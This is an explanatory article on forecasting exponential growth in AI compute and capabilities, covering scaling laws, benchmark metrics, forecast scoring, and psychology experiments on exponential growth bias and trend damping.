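# How people forecast exponential growth in AI capabilities and computing power

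## Exponential growth, scaling and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasting means estimating how much computing power AI developers will use, how well their systems will perform, and when those systems will reach a given level of ability. Forecasters use surveys, tournaments, prediction markets and mathematical models. Several of the quantities they forecast have grown exponentially for years, and people tend to underestimate exponential growth, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. Many forecasters expected slower progress than occurred, while others predicted milestones that were not reached by the dates they gave. Telling a poor forecast from an unlucky one requires understanding the arithmetic of growth, what drives AI performance, and how forecasts are scored.

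### Doubling times and the two kinds of axis

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its growth rate is the proportional increase per unit of time, such as 50% a year. Its doubling time is the time it takes to double. A quantity that starts at x0 and has a doubling time of d will, after a time t, have reached

x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/d)

A quantity that doubles every six months doubles six times in three years, so it grows from 5 to 320. For a yearly growth rate r, the doubling time in years is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the natural logarithm of 1 + r. A quantity that grows 50% a year doubles about every 1.7 years, and one that triples every year doubles about every 7.6 months. Growing by an order of magnitude (a factor of ten) takes about 3.3 doublings. Exponential growth can be slow, although "exponential" means fast in everyday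 speech. Savings that earn 2% a year grow exponentially, with a doubling time of 35 years.

Modest errors in the estimated growth rate lead to large errors in the predicted quantity. A quantity that doubles every six months grows by a factor of 1,024 over five years. A forecaster who assumed it doubled every eight months would expect growth by a factor of about 181, less than a fifth of the actual figure.

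The same exponential growth looks different on a linear chart and a logarithmic one. On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal amounts. On a logarithmic axis, they represent equal ratios, so if a quantity doubles every year, its rise from 1 to 2 is as tall as its rise from 512 to 1,024.

| Year | Value | Height on the linear chart | Height on the logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 mm | 0 mm |
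| 2 | 4 | 0.4 mm | 20 mm |
| 4 | 16 | 1.6 mm | 40 mm |
| 6 | 64 | 6 mm | 60 mm |
| 8 | 256 | 25 mm | 80 mm |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 mm | 100 mm |

On the linear chart, the line stays near the bottom for six years and then seems to shoot upwards, although the growth rate never changed. The position of the bend depends on when the chart is drawn. A chart drawn in year 6, with 64 at the top, would have much the same shape, but the sharp rise would seem to start in year 2. On the logarithmic chart, the series is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, so a real speed-up or slowdown shows as a bend. A line that has been straight so far may still bend later, because the early part of an S-curve (growth that starts out close to exponential, then slows and levels off) looks nearly the same.

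### Scaling laws

Language models learn by predicting text. During training, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Its prediction error, called the loss, is high when it gave the actual next token a low probability. Developers can lower the loss by using more training compute, more data, or a model with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

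Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how much each of these helps. They trained models that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss fell smoothly as a power law in compute, in data and in parameters, so long as a shortage of the other two did not get in the way. Such a fitted formula is known as a scaling law. In its simplest form it is

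L = a · C^(-b)

The loss L equals a constant a divided by C^b, where C is the compute and b is a small power. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage.

Kaplan and colleagues estimate that b is about 0.050 when compute is used as efficiently as possible. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(-0.05), or about 0.89, so a loss of 3.00 falls to 2.67. A second tenfold increase lowers it to 2.38, and a third to 2.12. Halving the original loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

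The simple formula cannot hold forever, because it would bring the loss close to zero, and text is never perfectly predictable. Later versions therefore add a floor. The best known is the "Chinchilla" law, published in 2022 and named after a model trained with it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted that law and estimated the floor at about 1.82. The refitted formula gives a loss of about 1.97 for a model of Chinchilla's size, 70 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Making both the model and the data ten times larger takes about a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss to about 1.89. The whole loss falls by only 4%, but the part above the floor falls by more than half. Forecasters may expect a dull or a striking new model depending on which figure they look at, but neither figure directly measures what the model can do.

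The same refit also shows why smooth curves should be trusted cautiously. Besiroglu and colleagues found that one of the original paper's three estimation methods gave faulty results because the fitting program stopped too early. The method's error bars were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but the researchers had probably done fewer than 500. The refit has a weakness too, as it relies on 240 data points read off a published chart. Even a sound fit becomes less certain when extrapolated beyond its data. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast's range with the logarithm of the distance extrapolated, so each further tenfold increase in compute adds to the possible error.

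Scaling laws explain why a steady gain in capability can need exponentially growing inputs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined scores from many tests into a single capability number for each model. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues report in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that this number rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, which means that each equal step up the capability scale requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If one step takes ten times as much compute, five steps take 100,000 times as much. Developers therefore have to keep multiplying their compute to maintain a constant pace. If they hold it constant, this source of progress stops, even though the scaling law still holds.

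Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If compute grows fourfold while algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold.

### What people forecast

Forecasts about AI are mostly about inputs, benchmark scores, time horizons or the dates of milestones. These behave so differently that success in forecasting one is little evidence of skill in forecasting another.

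Inputs such as training compute and spending are the most straightforward to forecast. They are measured in physical units or money, they have no ceiling near present levels, and past figures are often good enough to plot on a logarithmic axis. They don't directly measure what the resulting systems can do.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a score, usually the percentage of correct answers. No score can exceed 100%, and once the leading models all score near the top, the benchmark is saturated and no longer useful for distinguishing between them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give the example of MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. When it came out in 2020, the language model GPT-3 scored about 43%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many later models scored in the high 80s.

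Log-odds are a better unit of progress than percentage points, because scores have a ceiling and a floor at zero. The odds of success are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. For a score p, written as a fraction, the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)).

| Change in score | Odds before | Odds after | Change in log-odds |
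|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 1 to 49 | 1 to 24 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 1 to 9 | 1 to 4 | 0.81 |
| 45% to 55% | 9 to 11 | 11 to 9 | 0.40 |
| 96% to 98% | 24 to 1 | 49 to 1 | 0.71 |

In log-odds, a move from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%, and larger than a ten-point gain in the middle of the range. Log-odds are used because of how scores tend to behave. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models a score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. With the standard S-shape, the logistic curve, equal gains in capability produce equal gains in log-odds.

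Suppose a score starts at 2% and the odds of success double every six months. Over the next four years, the score rises to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72% and then 84%. Someone who saw the first rise, from 2% to 4%, and added two points every half-year would forecast 18% at the end of the four years. Someone who doubled the score every half-year would be close at first, then too high, and would forecast an impossible 128% after three years.

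Log-odds can also mislead. On a 100-question test, the difference between 2% and 4% is only two questions, which could be luck. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores 25% on average, so the useful range starts there. The true curve may also be an asymmetric S-shape, which Fogelson and colleagues derive by assuming that a model must get every token of an answer right.

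Time horizons avoid the ceiling. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the research organisation METR, introduced the measure and reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. To estimate a model's time horizon, the researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have the model attempt the same tasks. They then fit a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

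A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which models usually finish much faster. The even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and a model's chance on each one varies. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The estimates are also rough. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

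The same improvement can look small as a percentage and large as a time horizon. Fogelson and colleagues describe a simple model in which a task consists of many independent steps and the system must get all of them right. A system with a 1% chance of error at each step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. Halving the chance of error to 0.5% raises the success rate per step only from 99% to 99.5%, but it doubles the length of task the system has an even chance of completing, to 138 steps.

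Milestone forecasts give a date for an event, such as the first system that can do most paid work. The date depends on the rate of progress and on how much progress the event is judged to require, so an error in either one moves it. Suppose a milestone requires a time horizon of 160 hours and today's figure is 5 hours. The gap is five doublings, which take 35 months at seven months each or 20 months at four months each. If the milestone instead requires 1,280 hours, reaching it takes three more doublings.

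The wording of the event also matters. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. They note that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

### How to judge a forecast

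A forecast of a quantity usually has a median, the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to land above or below. For exponential quantities, the difference between the median and the outcome is a misleading measure of error. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles ten times, to 1,024. A forecaster who expected nine doublings would have predicted 512 and missed by 512, while one who expected eleven would have predicted 2,048 and missed by 1,024. Both were wrong by one doubling, but the high forecast's error is twice as large by this measure.

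Epidemiologists faced this problem with COVID-19 forecasts. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) recommend supplementing the usual scores with scores calculated from the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome. The log-scale error measures how far the forecaster misjudged the growth rate, so the two people above get the same score.

Forecasters often add a range, such as a 90% interval, which they think has a 90% chance of containing the outcome. Over many questions, about nine in ten outcomes should fall inside these intervals. This test, called coverage, checks one form of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives twenty independent 90% intervals, the chance that six or more miss is only about 1%, so that many misses would be strong evidence of overconfidence.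 Very wide intervals can easily pass the coverage test, so width matters too.

The Brier score is a common measure for forecasts of events that either happen or do not. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. If eight of ten such events happen, the average is 0.16. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and answering 100% would have scored 0.20.

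The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 4.6, while one who gave it 50% scores 0.69. Bosse and colleagues note that a few bad misses can therefore dominate the result.

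All these measures need many questions. If something happens that a forecaster gave a 10% chance, the forecast may have been poor, or this may be the one time in ten. Even a perfectly calibrated person who gives five independent 90% intervals has a 41% chance of missing at least once. A long list of questions can also provide less evidence than its length suggests. Twenty forecasts about twenty benchmarks in the same year all depend partly on how fast AI advanced that year, so one wrong guess about the pace can make most of them wrong. Misses in the same direction across several years and several groups of forecasters are much harder to explain by luck.

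Forecasters have hardly any track record to score on the most consequential milestones. Sarma and colleagues observe that nobody can yet check forecasts of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level) against an arrival date. They also note that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, vague ones.

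## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth

Answers in laboratory experiments on exponential growth are easier to score than forecasts of human-level AI, because the experimenter chooses the growth process and can calculate the right answer. Psychologists and economists have run such experiments since the 1970s, using pollution, savings and epidemics as examples, and the typical participant has usually answered too low. However, the size of the error depends heavily on how the question is worded, and the experiment that made this bias famous is in doubt.

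### The 1975 experiment and its critic

In 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published an experiment in which participants saw exponentially growing pollution figures, as a series of numbers or a graph, and estimated by intuition how the growth would continue. Most participants greatly underestimated it.

Wagenaar and Sagaria summed up the answers in a formula. If a quantity starts at x0 and multiplies by c in every period, its true size after t periods is x0 · c^t. The formula gives its perceived size as

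k · x0 · c^(βt)

where k is a constant and β is the share of the exponent that people take into account. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, report that k was 1 or slightly more and that β was typically below 0.2. A quantity that doubles every year for ten years grows 1,024-fold. Someone with a k of 1 and a β of 0.2 would expect it to grow fourfold.

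Wagenaar and Timmers found that a longer series did not help people to continue it. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made much smaller errors when a growing series was inverted into a shrinking one, for example by changing people per square kilometre to square kilometres per person. This was true for both numbers and graphs. Even with shrinking series, only about a quarter of the people who worked with numbers gave the mathematically correct answer.

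In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) re-examined the 1975 experiment and argues that its design has three critical faults. Hamann concludes that the study revealed the researchers' own errors about exponential growth rather than the participants'. Hundreds of academics had cited the study without discussing these faults.

If Hamann is right, the very low values of β from 1975 deserve little weight. The experiments of 1977 and 1978 offer only limited support, since they came from the same laboratory tradition and used the same kind of task. The same is true of a 1983 study by the psychologist Gideon Keren, which took both its theory and its method from Wagenaar's work, as Jones (1984) pointed out in *Perception of inflation*. A fault in the shared method could affect all these studies.

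Another difficulty with these tasks is that a few numbers never determine how a series must continue. The series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 looks like doubling, which gives 32 next, but it also fits a polynomial that gives 31. By the tenth number, doubling gives 512 and the polynomial gives 256. A participant who answers 31 has picked a different rule, without making a mistake in arithmetic. Jones argued that a polynomial model explained Keren's results better than the idea that people see an exponential and misjudge its rate. Keren (1984) disputed this in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, but agreed that how people arrive at their low answers was less clear than the fact that they give them.

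Experiments that state the growth rate don't have this problem. A savings account that pays a fixed 9% a year has only one correct balance after ten years, and an infection that doubles every three days has only one correct case count after thirty days. The best evidence for exponential growth bias comes from such experiments, which do not rely on the 1975 materials.

### How much compounding people leave out

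The economists Levy and Tasoff (2012), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, a working paper that later appeared in a journal, proposed a model for such cases. They imagine a saver who lets only part of the interest compound. A fraction α of the interest goes back into the account and earns more interest. The rest goes under the mattress and earns nothing. If the saver starts with an amount P and the interest rate is i, the perceived value after T periods is

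P · [(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT]

The first term is compound growth at the reduced rate αi. The second adds the remaining interest in equal instalments. The number α measures how accurate the saver is. When it is 1, the second term vanishes and the saver gets the right answer. When it is 0, the formula becomes P · (1 + iT), which is a straight line.

For a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year, i is 1, and the model gives these perceived values:

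| Years | No compounding (α = 0) | Partial compounding (α = 0.5) | True value (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.9 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 63 | 1,024 |

All three columns agree after one year because nothing has compounded yet, whereas under the 1975 formula people make errors from the first period. The two models also disagree about shrinking quantities. Something that loses 10% of its value every year keeps 59% after five years, but a person who ignores compounding would subtract 10% of the original five times and expect 50%. The older formula implies that people would instead overestimate what remains, and Levy and Tasoff's data were evidence against this.

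*Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) describes the model in a simpler form, as a weighted average of the straight line and the true curve. The two versions agree when α is 0 or 1, but not in between. With α at 0.5, the average gives 19-fold growth after five years of doubling, while the original gives about 10-fold, so an estimate of α from one version can't simply be used in the other.

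Levy and Tasoff then measured α in a representative sample of the US population. Participants answered quiz-like financial questions online and earned money for accuracy. They could use a calculator or ask a friend. About a third had an estimated α of 0, meaning they ignored compounding altogether. The median was 0.53, and 96% of participants had an α below 1. The 96% includes people who fell only slightly short, so the median is a better measure of the size of the error. In the model, a person with an α of 0.53 would expect yearly doubling to produce about 11-fold growth in five years, a third of the true amount. This is only a rough guide, because it applies an estimate based on ordinary interest rates to much faster growth.

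Age and education had no correlation with α, which suggests that ordinary experience does little to reduce the bias. In another of Levy and Tasoff's experiments, participants in a laboratory managed their income and spending over a simulated lifetime. They spent too much early on, often went bankrupt, and showed no sign of improving with practice.

The bias is also associated with lower savings. Among people of similar income, education and age, an α of 1 rather than 0 was associated with 62% more savings. The direction of causation is unclear, since people who save a lot have more chances to see money compound.

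### Rates, doubling times and dates

How much people err depends strongly on how the question describes growth. The clearest demonstration is Schonger and Sele (2020), *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*. On 25 and 26 March 2020, when the pandemic had closed Switzerland's schools and most of its shops, they ran an online experiment with 459 students at Swiss universities, excluding students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The most common subjects were law, medicine and architecture. The researchers paid everyone the same fee regardless of their answers and asked them not to use calculators.

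The students read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. Some read that cases grew by 26% a day, and others that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate. Some had to say how many cases there would be in 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million. Each student was randomly assigned one of the four versions.

| Growth described as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
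|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

In the last two rows, underestimating growth means giving too long a time.

The median answer of 15,000 was 1.5% of the correct figure of about a million. Growing from 974 cases to 15,000 takes only about four doublings, rather than the ten needed to reach a million. The typical student still did some compounding, since adding 26% of the original 974 every day for 30 days gives only about 8,600 cases. In Levy and Tasoff's model, an answer of 15,000 corresponds to an α of about 0.3.

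When students were given the doubling time, the median answer rose to the equivalent of about eight doublings. Much of the improvement probably came from easier arithmetic. Students who know that cases double every three days can divide 30 by 3 and double ten times in their heads, which is tedious but easier than multiplying by 1.26 thirty times, as they would have to if they knew only that cases grow by 26% a day. Schonger and Sele recommend the rule of 72, which estimates the doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate. For 26% daily growth, it gives about 2.8 days.

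The students did better when growth was slower. At 9% a day, or a doubling time of eight days, the correct number after 30 days is about 13,000. The median answer was 5,000 for students who saw the rate and 15,000, slightly too high, for those who saw the doubling time. Exponential growth bias is common, but the right wording can remove or even reverse it.

Asking when cases would reach a threshold, instead of how many there would be by a given date, helped most. This is partly because the number of cases depends exponentially on the number of doublings, while the time to reach a threshold is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time. Suppose cases double every three days and will reach a million in 30 days, but a student thinks they double every four days. Asked when cases will reach a million, the student would say 40 days, which is a third too long. Asked how many cases there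 will be in 30 days, the student would say about 176,000, which is less than a fifth of the correct number.

That can't be the whole explanation. Anyone who believes growth is slower than it is should underestimate it in both versions, even if by different amounts, but the share who underestimated growth fell from 90% to 42% when students who saw the daily rate had to give a time. The students weren't extending a straight line either. If the first day's 253 new cases were repeated every day, reaching a million would take almost 11 years, and the median student said 30 days.

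The question probably helped by mentioning a million cases, since students only had to estimate when the outbreak would reach that size. A student who has to supply the number must be willing to write down a figure a thousand times larger than the starting one. Some students may also have been right by luck, because thirty days is a natural guess for a spreading disease. But luck is a poor explanation for the answers about the slower outbreak, where the correct time was about 80 days. The median answer there was 90 days when growth was described by its daily rate and 80 days when it was described by its doubling time. Schonger and Sele mention anthropological evidence that people naturally use logarithmic scales, though they add that this need not make logarithmic problems intuitive.

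The students had more trouble comparing two rates of growth. Schonger and Sele told some of them that hand-washing and social distancing would slow the growth in cases from 26% a day to 9%, and told others that these measures would lengthen the doubling time from three days to eight. They then asked how many cases this would avoid within 30 days. The correct answer is about 985,000. The median answer was 8,600 among students who saw daily rates and 82,000 among those who saw doubling times.

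These answers were too low even compared with the students' own estimates. Each student also estimated the number of cases at the fast rate and at the slow rate, and the difference between the two is the number of cases the measures would avoid. Among students who answered the comparison question first, 66% of those who saw rates and 76% of those who saw doubling times gave a number smaller than the difference between their own two estimates. People who misjudge one growth path can evidently misjudge the gap between two paths even more. Asking about time again removed most of the error. The measures would delay the millionth case by about 50 days, and the median answers were 60 and 50 days.

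### Knowing about the bias

Most of these students suspected that people underestimate exponential growth. Schonger and Sele showed them the question about fast growth again and asked how others had answered it. Of those who had estimated case numbers, 83% in the group with daily rates and 91% in the group with doubling times thought most others' answers were too low. They were right, but most of them had also answered too low themselves.

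The students who had estimated a time were less perceptive about others' answers. Two-thirds believed that most others had given too long a time, but only a minority had. They seem to have known the general story about exponential growth and applied it without checking whether it fitted the question.

Levy and Tasoff tested whether people doubt their own answers by offering to sell laboratory participants the correct answers to questions they were paid to answer accurately. A person should be willing to pay about as much for the correct answer as they expect to lose through error. Errors cost participants $13.94 on average, but they would pay only $5.76 for the correct answer. Levy and Tasoff infer from this gap that participants expected to earn 74% more than they did. Some people may dislike buying the answer to a quiz, which would make them look more confident than they were.

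Thomas Langer, of the University of Münster's finance centre, reports that participants in another experiment that paid for accuracy greatly overestimated how accurate their intuitive judgements were. Yet on average they were also willing to pay too much for help with the arithmetic. A calculator prevents multiplication errors, but it can't help someone who misunderstands how growth works and enters the wrong calculation. Perhaps people know that the arithmetic is hard but don't suspect that their idea of growth is wrong.

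### Graphs and logarithmic axes

In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend linear or exponential trends in scatterplots. They varied how far the points strayed from the curve and whether the vertical axis was linear or logarithmic. Some participants answered by pointing at the chart and others by naming a number.

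People extended linear trends accurately and with little bias. They underestimated exponential trends when the points were noisy, regardless of how they gave their answers. The errors looked as though people sometimes mistook an exponential curve for a quadratic one, which also bends upwards but eventually grows more slowly.

Exponential growth is easy to mistake for quadratic growth. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 16 after four years. The quadratic curve that best fits its five yearly values is within 0.7 of each, so modest noise would hide the difference. Four years later, the quadratic curve has reached 67 and the exponential one 256. A person who took the growth to be quadratic could see that it was speeding up and still forecast only about a quarter of the correct value.

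Ciccione and colleagues found that the bias was smaller when the curve had no noise. A logarithmic axis also reduced it, by turning the curve into a straight line, which people extend well. However, graphs do not always improve estimates. Levy and Tasoff showed some of their participants a graph of $100 growing at the relevant interest rate, and it made no difference to their accuracy.

People are more likely to misdescribe what a chart shows when its axis is logarithmic, but they make worse predictions when the axis is linear. Someone who reads a logarithmic chart as if it were linear mistakes repeated doublings for growth by a constant amount. The choice of axis therefore depends on whether readers need to understand the amounts or extend the trend.

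### Mathematical training and correction

The evidence on whether mathematical training reduces the bias is inconsistent. In Ciccione and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more mathematics showed less bias. In another comparison, humanities and formal-science students had similar trouble with logarithmic and linear charts, but the formal-science students improved more after a short lesson. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (2022), a plan for a systematic review, cites studies that found the bias even among people with advanced mathematical education.

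These findings may be compatible. People who have studied exponential functions know how to calculate compound growth, but they may not do so when a question invites a quick guess. If so, a reminder would help them more than it would help people who don't know how to do the calculation.

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test reminders on a real case of exponential growth. Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran three online experiments with members of the US public in March 2020 (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). In the first, participants described the spread of the virus as if it were close to linear.

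In the second experiment, a randomly chosen half of the participants read a short text before they guessed the number of US cases on each day from 17 to 23 March. It warned that many people wrongly imagine cases rising at a constant pace, and added that the number was doubling every three days. The instruction worked, mainly by making people's guesses curve upwards more. The third experiment took people through the calculation step by step, according to *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, which describes a replication with political science students. Participants who received help in Lammers and colleagues' experiments also supported social distancing more.

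The short text both warned people about a mistake and gave them a doubling time. Schonger and Sele's results suggest that the doubling time alone could have produced a good part of the improvement. The participants were also guessing real case numbers, so a participant might have guessed low because they had not followed the news.

Schonger and Sele cite some experiments in which teaching people about exponential growth partly reduced the bias and others in which it did almost nothing. After a general lesson, people still have to recognise the next exponential problem and distrust their first answer to it, which they don't have to do when the question states the doubling time.

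### From students to expert forecasters

An analyst who forecasts the computing power used to train AI has past figures and a spreadsheet, and can raise 1.26 to the thirtieth power in a second. The students in Switzerland had agreed to do without such help, so their errors are weak evidence about professional calculations. The situation of Levy and Tasoff's participants was closer to the analyst's, since they could use any tool they liked, and they still did poorly. But they may not have used any, and members of the public answering a quiz had less reason to bother than someone whose job is forecasting. The experiments are most relevant to experts who answer a survey in a few minutes without working anything out.

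The experimenters also told participants the growth rate and kept it constant for as long as the question required, but real growth rates change. An outbreak that began with 974 cases and doubled every three days would pass nine million cases, more than the population of Switzerland in 2020, in about 40 days, so it would soon have to slow down. In these experiments, any answer below the exponential curve counts as a mistake. In a real forecast, such an answer might reflect a sound judgement that growth will level off, or an unjustified expectation that it will, which psychologists call trend damping.

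A low forecast alone doesn't show that an expert has exponential growth bias. A forecaster who mistakes a six-month doubling time for an eight-month one expects 181-fold growth in five years instead of 1,024-fold. Another who knows the right doubling time but underestimates compounding, with an α of about 0.68, makes the same forecast. Better data would correct the first error, while calculating the growth with a spreadsheet would correct the second. Telling the two errors apart requires asking forecasters for their expected doubling time as well as the final figure.

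## Experiments on why people flatten trends and resist what they imply

Errors in compounding can't fully explain low forecasts, because people also forecast too low when a steep trend rises in a straight line. They expect the trend to flatten more than the data they are shown imply, which is called trend damping. They also damp falling trends, which makes those forecasts too high. Many trends outside the laboratory do flatten, so damping can be sensible. Other experiments have tested whether people also reject forecasts because they dislike them.

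### Three explanations for trend damping

Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested three explanations for why people flatten trends. The under-adjustment explanation is that forecasters start from the last value in the series and adjust too little for the trend. The context explanation is that the flattening resulted from the design of earlier experiments. Participants saw a mixture of rising and falling series and may have pulled each forecast towards the average trend they had seen, which is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty about a noisy series. The adaptation explanation is that people apply expectations from everyday life, where growth usually slows as it uses up resources. Animal populations, tumours and the spread of new technologies, for example, often follow S-curves.

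Under-adjustment can make forecasts too flat but never too steep. Harvey and Reimers therefore included curves that were already levelling off, to see whether people's forecasts for them would be too steep.

The first experiment ran online and drew 793 sets of data, of which the researchers kept 662. Participants acted as advisers to a company. They looked at a chart of 50 past sales figures, clicked where they expected the next eight, and then saw the right answers. Each did this for 20 charts. The curves followed the formula

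y = 50 + 300 · (x/50)^k

where x is the sales period and y is the height on the screen in pixels. When k is less than 1 the curve levels off, when k is 1 it is a straight line, and when k is more than 1 it bends upwards. The researchers scattered the points around each curve at random, by a little or a lot.

People's forecasts were too low for most of the curves that bent upwards and too high for the curves that were levelling off fastest. Harvey and Reimers call the second error anti-damping, and under-adjustment can't explain it. Both errors were larger when the points were noisier, as one would expect if people rely more on prior expectations when the data are unclear.

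People's forecasts for a curve also depended on the other charts they saw. Two groups saw the same two upward-bending curves, but one group saw them among flatter curves and the other among curves that all bent upwards. The group that saw the flatter curves gave lower forecasts for the two shared curves.

A second experiment used only straight lines and paid its 299 participants, with bonuses for accuracy. They made the shallowest lines too steep and the steepest lines too shallow, so laziness alone does not explain the errors.

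The third experiment tested the context explanation by showing each participant only one series, so they had no others to average it with. The researchers kept data from 965 of the 1,265 participants. These people still flattened straight lines and upward-bending curves, and they still exaggerated curves that were levelling off, though by less. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people have learned what growth typically looks like, most recently from the charts in the experiment itself, and pull their forecasts towards it because steep trends look too steep to them and shallow ones too shallow.

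This conclusion rests mainly on ruling out the two rival explanations, because nobody measured the participants' prior experience. The most direct support is Keren's 1983 study, in which Canadians and Israelis forecast food prices that had risen exponentially. The Israelis, who had lived with higher inflation, flattened the trend much less. But Keren's method came from the 1975 pollution experiment, whose design Hamann disputes.

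The experiments also covered a narrow range of growth. Their steepest curve had a k of 2.25, and its height above the baseline rose by only 40% over the eight periods that people forecast. Forecasts about AI often cover growth by a factor of a hundred or more.

Some of the flattening comes from the chart format. In four experiments with more than 4,000 people, Reimers and Harvey (2022, *Bars, lines and points*) found that people made lower forecasts from bar charts than from line or point charts of the same series. A learned expectation about growth shouldn't produce this difference.

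### When flattening a trend is sensible

Statistical forecasts of real data often improve when the trend is damped on purpose. A simple forecast starts from the current level and adds the same amount for every future period. A damped forecast multiplies that amount by a number φ, slightly below 1, once for the first period, twice for the second, and so on:

forecast = level + trend · (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

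Here h is the number of periods ahead. If sales are 100 and rising by 10 a period, the simple forecast for eight periods ahead is 180. With φ at 0.9, the damped forecast is 151, and it never rises above 190, however large h is.

The M competitions tested forecasting methods on large collections of real series, mostly from business and economics. Harvey and Reimers cite a 1985 study in which Gardner and McKenzie compared forecasts with and without damping on the 1,001 series of the first competition, M1. Damping improved the forecasts at longer horizons, and a similar comparison on the 3,003 series of the M3 competition confirmed this. Gardner and McKenzie also concluded that noisy or erratic series need more damping, and people damp such series more without being told to.

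So someone who knows only the recent past of a series should usually expect its trend to weaken. Another reason to expect this is that people tend to notice a trend because it has been unusually steep, and part of that steepness may have been luck.

The competitions support damping on average, but they don't show when a particular trend will slow. Past values help little in predicting that while growth is still far from its limit. Suppose three quantities start at 1 and at first double every year. Two follow logistic curves, one with a ceiling of 2,000 and the other with a ceiling of a million. The third has no ceiling.

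| Year | Ceiling of 2,000 | Ceiling of 1 million | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 32 |
| 10 | 677 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 1,885 | 31,728 | 32,768 |

After five years, the three values are within 2% of one another, and any realistic measurement error would hide the difference. Ten years later, the lowest is about a seventeenth of each of the other two. A forecaster in year 5 who expects a slowdown may be right, but needs a reason from outside the series, such as a shortage of money, materials or customers. If the known limits lie well beyond the forecast period, flattening the trend makes the forecast worse.

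Flattening a trend is wrong when the question fixes the growth rate, as the savings and infection questions did. It is also hard to defend when a forecaster predicts a slowdown every year and the outcome always exceeds the forecast, because the typical growth path they have in mind doesn't suit the quantity they are forecasting.

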